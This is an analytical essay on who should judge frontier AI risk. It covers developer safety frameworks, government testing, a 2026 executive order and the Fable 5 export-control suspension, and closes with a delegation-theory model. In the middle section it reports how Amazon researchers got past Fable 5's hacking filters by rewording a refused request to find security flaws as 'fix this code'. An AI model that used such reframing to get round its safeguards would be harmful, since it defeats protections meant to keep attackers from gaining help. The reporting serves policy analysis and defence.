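# Should governments or AI developers judge the risks of AI models?

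## What a judgement about model risk involves and who makes it now

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of developers train them, and each developer decides whether to offer its model to the public, to selected customers, or only to its own staff. All of these count as deployment. Some frontier models can find flaws in software or help someone make a pathogen, so before deployment, and again whenever new evidence appears, someone has to decide whether the model is safe enough. Tests inform that decision but rarely settle it, so it usually requires judgement, and people disagree about whether the developer or a government should make it.

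As of December 2026, developers make most of these judgements themselves. In the United States and Britain, government bodies test some models by agreement with the companies, and since June 2026 a US executive order has given an intelligence agency a role in the process. Dividing the decision into parts makes it easier to see how much of it each party controls.

### Five steps

1. Choose the tests. Someone picks which dangers to look for and which tasks would reveal them.
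2. Run the tests. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer system. Other tests measure its safeguards, the measures that stop people from using it for harm, such as a filter that blocks requests.
3. Interpret the results. A score on a test has to become an estimate of what would happen in the world.
4. Set the acceptable-risk threshold, meaning the level of expected harm above which a model should not be deployed.
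5. Act. The choices are to release the model, to restrict it (to certain customers, say, or with stronger safeguards), or to withdraw it from service, as happened to Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026.

In practice, these steps repeat. A developer may release a model, learn from its users that a safeguard is weak, and start again with new tests.

### What a hacking test leaves open

Suppose testers give a model a practice network to attack. The model refuses while its safeguards are on, but breaks in once the testers switch them off.

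Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently give the US government's testing body models with reduced or removed safeguards. This makes sense because a filter that blocks requests also stops testers from finding out what the underlying model can do.

Even if both results in the example are reliable, they don't settle whether to release the model. That depends on how soon attackers will find a jailbreak (a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should prevent) and how many of them could have carried out the attack anyway. It also depends on whether thieves could copy the model and run it without a filter, and on how quickly defenders, who may be using the same model, can repair the flaws it finds. These are factual questions with right answers, but nobody knows them on the day of the decision, so experts estimate.

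The rest of the judgement is about values, because someone has to decide how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. A decision-maker can restrict a model that was safe enough (a false alarm) or allow one that was not (a missed danger). A false alarm deprives people of the model, including defenders who would have used it to repair software, and a missed danger may lead to deaths.

Whether to release a model depends on how bad a missed danger would be compared with a false alarm, as well as on how likely the model is to be unsafe. Let *p* be the probability that the model is not safe enough, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a missed danger. Restricting the model has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and releasing it has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, so restricting is the better choice when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). In an invented example, one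 person thinks a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the cut-off at 1/21, or about 5%. Another thinks it is five times as bad, which puts the cut-off at 1/6, or about 17%. If both put *p* at 10%, the first would restrict the model and the second would release it. A further hacking test would make them agree only if it moved their shared estimate below about 5% or above about 17%.

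The sum is too simple in at least two ways. It leaves out options between release and restriction, such as release to vetted customers, which make both errors less harmful. *F* and *M* also depend partly on facts. Experts can estimate how many people an attack would hurt, but their expertise doesn't settle how to weigh those people against the benefits to everyone else. The distinction between facts and values still matters for who should decide, because a developer may know better than anyone how well its filters work, but that knowledge gives it no special standing to say how much danger the public should accept.

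### Developers and their safety frameworks

Developers currently do all five steps for their own models. Most of the rules they follow are in their safety frameworks, published documents that specify which test results trigger which precautions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, is built around a table of capability thresholds. A model crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage and to use it. Anthropic plans to maintain protections for such models, including filters on what users ask and what the model answers, exemptions from those filters for trusted users, an ongoing search for new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights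 (the numbers that make up the trained model).

Anthropic recommends a more demanding standard than this plan for the whole industry. A developer should be able to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its product or stealing the model's weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

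The threshold is a description in words, and whether a model passes it depends heavily on how the assessor interprets "significantly" and "strong". Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

Even a threshold with numbers in it requires judgement. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include such automation. Someone still has to decide whether a given model could replace those staff at that cost. In February, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a related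 threshold, and added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic has also changed its policy on acceptable risk. Before February 2026, it was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because it reasons that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It has replaced the old commitment with published reports on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The company still sets the threshold, but that threshold may now depend on what other companies do. But Anthropic writes in the same policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are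 adequate.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework shows in more detail how results lead to a finding. It has three tiers for hacking. A model in the lowest tier gives about as much help as public sources, or some technical help with attacks that use known methods. A model in the middle tier removes bottlenecks for small organisations carrying out attacks, for instance by running whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the top tier can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a single high-level instruction.

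OpenAI first runs automated tests with thresholds fixed in advance. A score below the threshold can help rule out that the model has reached a new tier. Since a higher score doesn't prove that it has, OpenAI then gathers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. The finding is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

Two details of the procedure show that a seemingly technical step also involves value judgements. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's ability as a minimum, because better tools and prompts may later draw out more. It has also treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. In doing so, it chose to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed dangers, which seems sensible, though no test result required it.

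OpenAI defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. Its rules for accepting leftover risk set no probability of such harm above which the company would hold a model back. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its older and broader set of rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

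OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical hacking ability. Although the evidence was preliminary, OpenAI began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, where before it had monitored only certain training runs and tests. It also applied its strictest security rules to all work involving the model, and much of that work stopped until staff could move it to safer systems. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident involving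 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

The Astra episode is decent evidence that a threshold can change what a developer does before anyone is certain, even when the change somewhat disadvantages the developer. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and chose the response, and it said in the same announcement that it would revise the framework.

Outside checks on AI companies' risk judgements are beginning to appear. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which also reports that President Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing". The companies are due to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

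### Government testing by agreement

Two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), do much of the official testing. Both test frontier models before release, with the developers' consent. They choose and run their own tests and judge the results, as far as their staff and budgets allow. Neither has blocking power, the legal authority to stop or reverse a deployment.

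By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Edwards. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its staff examine models before and after public release, in classified settings if necessary. It already had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI's testing is voluntary too, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues judge in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the British government's role is more firmly institutionalised than the American one.

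CAISI's position in 2026 supports them. The Commerce Department announced the three agreements on 5 May, but the announcement was gone from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing internally, but outsiders no longer had its assessment of a model to compare with the developer's own.

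### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) on 2 June. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up the following process.

The agencies first develop classified benchmarks to test how good a model is at hacking, and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then decides whether a particular model is one, after consulting other officials.

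Participation is voluntary for developers. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to select those partners. Under the order, the period ends with the release to partners, whose early access is meant to help secure critical infrastructure. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release, which is later and wider.

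Section 3 closes with a disclaimer: nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model.

In terms of the five steps, the order gives the government its own tests for one kind of danger, hacking, and its own interpretation of the results. The benchmarks don't cover biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The NSA's threshold measures ability rather than acceptable risk, and a model that is extremely good at hacking may still be safe enough to release with strong safeguards or only to defenders. The order sets no limit on acceptable risk, and the label doesn't require the developer to hold a model back. On paper, the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable and what to do about it.

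The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and the public cannot comment on the criteria. It also expects that companies could come to feel obliged to join a voluntary scheme if participation is wide. Levi and colleagues add that a developer that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts. These pressures do not amount to a licensing requirement, but a company that depends on federal customers might not feel entirely free to refuse.

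### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time. At the start of August, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. By early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company had submitted Astra for review under the framework and found the process "productive", as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place.

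The government has not published the text. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. A White House spokesperson told TechRadar that even unclassified material need not go to everyone (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No later release is known.

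Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of records that came with the refusal. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, identify trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished.

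*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products and which customers get access. The index supports the claim about customers, at least for early access. It doesn't show officials approving or refusing a release, and the order gives them no power to do so. Outsiders cannot check whether the framework goes further than the order. They cannot check its legal basis either, because the government cited a draft executive order from May that it is also withholding.

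## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

Ten days after President Trump signed the executive order of 2 June, which disclaims any licensing power, the US Commerce Department used export law to take Anthropic's public AI model Fable 5 out of service. Anthropic considered the model safe enough to offer to everyone, but the administration disagreed, and the model was offline for nearly three weeks. A lot is known about the dispute, but much of it comes from Anthropic or from anonymous officials.

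### The release on 9 June

In April Anthropic had given a model called Mythos Preview only to a small group of companies, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The companies belonged to a programme called Project Glasswing and were meant to repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on a single underlying model. It gave Glasswing members Mythos 5, with the safeguards against hacking lifted, and released Fable 5 to the public with those safeguards in place.

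The most important safeguard was a set of filters, smaller AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry. When a filter triggers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to catch some harmless requests, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way to use the model as if it had no safeguards, without finding one. UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short testing period.

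Officials knew about the release in advance. A source close to Anthropic said that the government did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company made the much stronger claim that the government had approved the deployment. Both claims come from Anthropic's side.

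### From a phone call to a shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reports, without describing what they had found.

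On 12 June senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. A White House official told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that officials had by then consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Anthropic says the government called at about 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

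The directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or making it available to any foreign person, "wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

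The directive mentioned only foreigners, but Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the worldwide shutdown was intentional. When Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline and called Lutnick that night, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, knows of no earlier case in which the US government used export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). CAISI has no power to block models, but its parent department used export controls to do so. A court could still rule against the department, and an Anthropic customer has sued to overturn the directive.

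### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Reuters, which saw the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. A 2018 statute lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an existing regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Lutnick did not explain what he thought the jailbreak would let these users do.

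David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote on 13 June that the jailbreak had defeated the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks found it hard to see how a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could be anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He described this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of it is second-hand. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company ever refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

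An administration official told Axios that the government singled out Anthropic because no other company's model had passed the bar that Mythos set. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

None of this quite explains why the directive covered Mythos 5, which had no hacking safeguards for a jailbreak to defeat. Two other reports might explain it. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites an unnamed source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

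The other report concerns the Glasswing membership list. Herrera and Nolan summarise Washington Post reporting that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report may have set off the directive without being the main reason for it.

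### What the jailbreak produced

The most detailed public description of Amazon's work comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic showed her the paper privately. She told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account of the experiment:

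1. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, and added new code in which they had planted flaws.
2. They gave the code to three models (Fable 5, Mythos and Opus) and told them to look for security problems in it. Fable 5 would not.
3. When the researchers changed the request to "fix this code", Fable 5 complied.
4. In several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

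Moussouris does not consider this a bypass. Defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and she argues that removing the model's ability to do the same would make it worse at defence.

Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describes slightly more serious behaviour than its statement of 12 June, which had mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, already known flaws. In one case, Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic calls this a borderline case involving routine defensive work, but the filters let through something close to exploit development, which is on Anthropic's published list of what they should block.

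Anthropic's stronger argument is that weaker models could do the same. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, but the results are plausible, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* describes the abilities in Amazon's report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

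Weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's test, so the test couldn't show whether "fix this code" would also get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic concludes that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level ability. That fairly describes the reported results, but Anthropic's post doesn't mention trying the technique on harder code, which would have done the most to settle the argument. The government may have tried this. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests but didn't say what they found.

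More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Moussouris, who also signed it, acknowledges that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so the letter is weak evidence about the jailbreak. It is still good evidence of how much defenders value these models.

### The new filter and the return of the models

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already resolved everything and was only fine-tuning further changes. The official said CAISI and the NSA decided that the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. Anthropic's timeline doesn't include a rejected first attempt.

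Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the partners were more than 100 US companies and institutions. The letter also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, and recorded a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This sequence is odd if the jailbreak was the main worry, since the version without hacking safeguards returned before the version with them. It makes more sense if officials cared mostly about who was using the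 models.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He cited an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, and wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". It was unclear which changes had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

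The change Anthropic describes is a new filter trained to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model's answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers only that technique, so it gives little indication of how well the filter would block future jailbreaks.

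The new filter also wrongly blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many more, so outsiders can't weigh this drawback against the filter's benefit. Each wrong block does fairly little harm, because Opus 4.8 still answers the request. But the filter's benefit may be small for the same reason. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the flaws in Amazon's report, so an attacker looking for those flaws loses almost nothing when a request is redirected to it. The filter is worthwhile only if the technique could have drawn something better out of Fable 5 than Opus 4.8 provides, and nobody has shown that publicly.

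CAISI's view is publicly known only through other people's accounts. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". According to the US official, however, CAISI found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Both accounts can be true, since safeguards may be very strong overall and still let one technique through. But if CAISI did think highly of the original safeguards, the government's own testers may have been closer to Anthropic's view than to that of the officials who shut the model down. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the directive rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that CAISI handles the department's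 assessment work.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that neither side had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores:

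- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. A top score means that it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts. If the score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to having a working attack.
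- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The total sets a minimum. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it.

Amazon's technique would rate as fairly easy to discover, since "fix this code" is about as simple as a prompt can be and newspapers soon published it. Its breadth looks modest, because it worked on several flaws but Anthropic mentions attack code for only one of them. Ease of weaponization is probably in the middle, because the prompt was easy but the researchers then had to do several steps by hand. None of these scores matters if the capability gain is zero, and on Anthropic's evidence it is zero or close to it. The jailbreak would then be CJS-0, or a low level if an assessor saw a small gain. If officials were right that the bypass gave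 access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos, capability gain and breadth would both be high, and the jailbreak could be near the top of the scale.

So the scale would not have ended the dispute, though it would have shown both sides which experiment to run. It also builds in Anthropic's main argument, because it measures danger relative to whatever else is available. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find the software flaw Log4Shell before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. That seems reasonable for a flaw everyone knows about, but less reasonable for abilities in general, since a jailbreak's score falls whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even if attackers as a whole become more dangerous.

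### Disputed facts and disputed risk

The central factual question was what the jailbreak could get out of Fable 5. Anthropic tended to compare outputs, and showed that other models could match what Amazon's researchers obtained, while officials tended to compare the underlying models, and pointed out that no other model on the market was as good at hacking as Mythos. Both statements could be true. The remaining disagreement was over whether the jailbreak gave access to the abilities that make Mythos special, which further tests could have settled. Whether a Chinese group had used Mythos was also a factual question, but one for intelligence agencies, and Anthropic could not respond to evidence it had not seen.

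Better tests would not have settled how much remaining risk to accept. Anthropic thinks that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch abuse by monitoring, so that Fable 5 would be about as risky as models already on the market. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think that is impossible, so insisting on it would in effect have ruled out any public version of Mythos. Officials eventually accepted less, since Fable 5 came back with a filter that is imperfect by Anthropic's own figure.

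The official who wanted the models locked down until the government had hardened its systems had a more defensible position. A pause of a few weeks does much less harm than a permanent ban, so even a small probability of disaster could justify it. But the pause was still disruptive. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a member of parliament who said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. The shutdown also worked against the goal of hardening systems, because for two weeks it took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to repair critical software. Neither side published an estimate of this disruption or of the harm that the pause might prevent.

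Later events don't show who was right. The original Fable 5 was public for less than four days and came back with a different filter, so nobody will find out what attackers would have done with it over several months. Anthropic had changed the safeguards by the time the government lifted the controls, so the government's decision doesn't prove that the controls were unnecessary. The new filter doesn't prove that the old safeguards were inadequate either, because a company whose best products are offline will probably agree to changes it considers pointless.

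### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a new model ready during the same weeks but avoided a public fight. Semafor reports that it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI had previewed the model's abilities to the government and limited the first release at the government's request. Its announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, described the customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The wording doesn't make clear whether officials could have removed a partner from the list.

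OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" and the strongest path to wider availability in the coming weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. OpenAI was giving a reason to cooperate with the government, not claiming that GPT-5.6 was too dangerous for the public. Outsiders don't know what officials saw in the preview, so they can't tell whether OpenAI agreed with the officials' assessment or accepted a delay to avoid a directive. The request was not an order, but it came two weeks after Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order.

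Staging the release of GPT-5.6 at least made caution less disruptive. Nobody lost a model they had already built into their work, and selected customers could use GPT-5.6 while officials looked at it, but everyone else had to wait. On 3 July, two days after Fable 5 returned to the public, Axios reported that GPT-5.6 was still on hold and that OpenAI was in daily technical talks with the government about releasing it.

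## When the better-informed party should decide

When Anthropic and the US government disagreed about Fable 5, the company knew more about its own filters but also had more money at stake. Economists call this a delegation problem, in which someone must decide whether to leave a decision to a party that knows more but may want something different. Delegating makes use of that party's knowledge but lets its interests distort the choice. The theory is much simpler than any real decision about an AI model, but it gives a way to work out how biased a developer can be before a less informed government should decide instead.

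### One number and a biased expert

The theory goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström, whose early papers include *On the Theory of Delegation* (1980). The standard textbook case has only a few elements, and Ball and Gao (2023) use it as their running example in *Benefiting from Bias*.

Suppose the right degree of permissiveness for a new AI model is a number *x* between 0 and 1, where 0 means the developer keeps the model to itself and 1 means it releases the model to everyone with hardly any safeguards. Before anyone investigates, all values of *x* are equally likely. The loss is the squared distance between the chosen number and *x*, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1, and being too strict is as bad as being too permissive by the same amount.

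The developer knows *x*, the choice best for the public, but prefers *x* + *b*, where *b* is its decision bias. The government wants *x* but doesn't know it, and it can't use fines or payments to change what the developer wants.

If the developer decides, it is always too permissive by *b*, so the loss is *b*². If the government decides knowing nothing, its best choice is 1/2, and its average loss is the average squared distance between 1/2 and a number spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is 1/12. The developer is therefore the better decision-maker as long as *b* is below the square root of 1/12, or about 0.29.

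The government can also let the developer choose freely up to a cap, *c*. The cap matters only when the developer wants more than *c*, which happens when *x* is above *c* − *b*. The government can't tell these cases apart, so the best single choice for all of them is the average value of *x* among them, which is halfway between *c* − *b* and 1. The best cap equals that average, which gives *c* = 1 − *b*, so a more biased developer should have a lower cap.

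The loss under this cap has two parts:

1. When *x* is below 1 − 2*b*, the developer gets its way and the loss is *b*². This happens in a share 1 − 2*b* of cases, which contributes *b*² − 2*b*³.
2. In the remaining share, 2*b*, the choice stays at 1 − *b* while *x* runs from 1 − 2*b* up to 1. The error runs evenly from *b* too permissive to *b* too strict. Its average square is *b*²/3, which contributes 2*b*³/3.

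The total is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, for any *b* up to 1/2. Ball and Gao recount Holmström's proof that a simple range of permitted choices is the best arrangement in this case. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) showed that the same holds much more generally if the two sides' preferences are close enough.

### Asking the developer for advice

A government could instead keep the decision and ask the developer what *x* is, but the developer has a reason to exaggerate. If officials believed its reports, it would report *x* + *b*. Officials who expected this would discount whatever it told them.

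In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that the adviser ends up revealing only which of several intervals the truth lies in, and that the intervals are less informative when the two sides' preferences are further apart. When *b* is 0.1, the developer can credibly report only whether *x* is below or above 0.3. The government then picks the middle of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. When *x* is exactly 0.3, the developer's favourite choice is 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by naming the wrong interval. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the developer can't credibly report anything.

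| Who decides | Expected loss | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, freely | *b*² | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Developer, below a cap of 1 − *b* | *b*² − 4*b*³/3 | 0.0087 | 0.054 |
| Government, after the developer's advice | depends on the intervals | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Government, knowing nothing | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, the developer's knowledge improves decisions far more than the bias distorts them, and the cap adds little. When *b* is 0.3, a free developer does slightly worse than an ignorant government, but a capped developer does about a third better than that government. The cap of 0.7 prevents the most reckless choices and still uses the developer's knowledge when caution is needed. The capped developer's advantage disappears only when *b* reaches 0.5, because the cap is then also 0.5 and the developer always chooses it.

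Listening to the developer without handing over the decision is never the best option here. The developer's advice is informative only when *b* is below 0.25, and for all those values the loss is lower if the developer decides. Dessein (2002) showed more generally, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, that delegation beats communication unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

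There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. First, the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's theory can only make claims, whereas a developer can give officials the model to test. That evidence should reduce the government's loss. Second, the theory takes the expert's knowledge as given. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to learn, and found cases where taking the expert's advice works better than delegating the decision. An expert who will make the decision learns what serves its own purposes, while one who has to persuade somebody else may gather information that is useful to both. This seems relevant to AI because developers choose most of their own tests.

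A developer may still prefer not to be asked. In *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, Melumad and Shibano (1991) found that when the two sides disagree enough, letting them communicate helps the decision-maker and harms the informed party. They suggest this could explain some legal limits on what regulators may ask for.

### A government with some knowledge and its own bias

Real governments know something about frontier models, and officials may have reasons of their own to be too strict or too lax. Let *s* be the average squared error in the government's estimate of *x* after it has done its own tests, and let *g* be its decision bias. If its errors are as likely to be high as low, its expected loss is *s* + *g*². The developer should decide only if

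*b*² < *s* + *g*².

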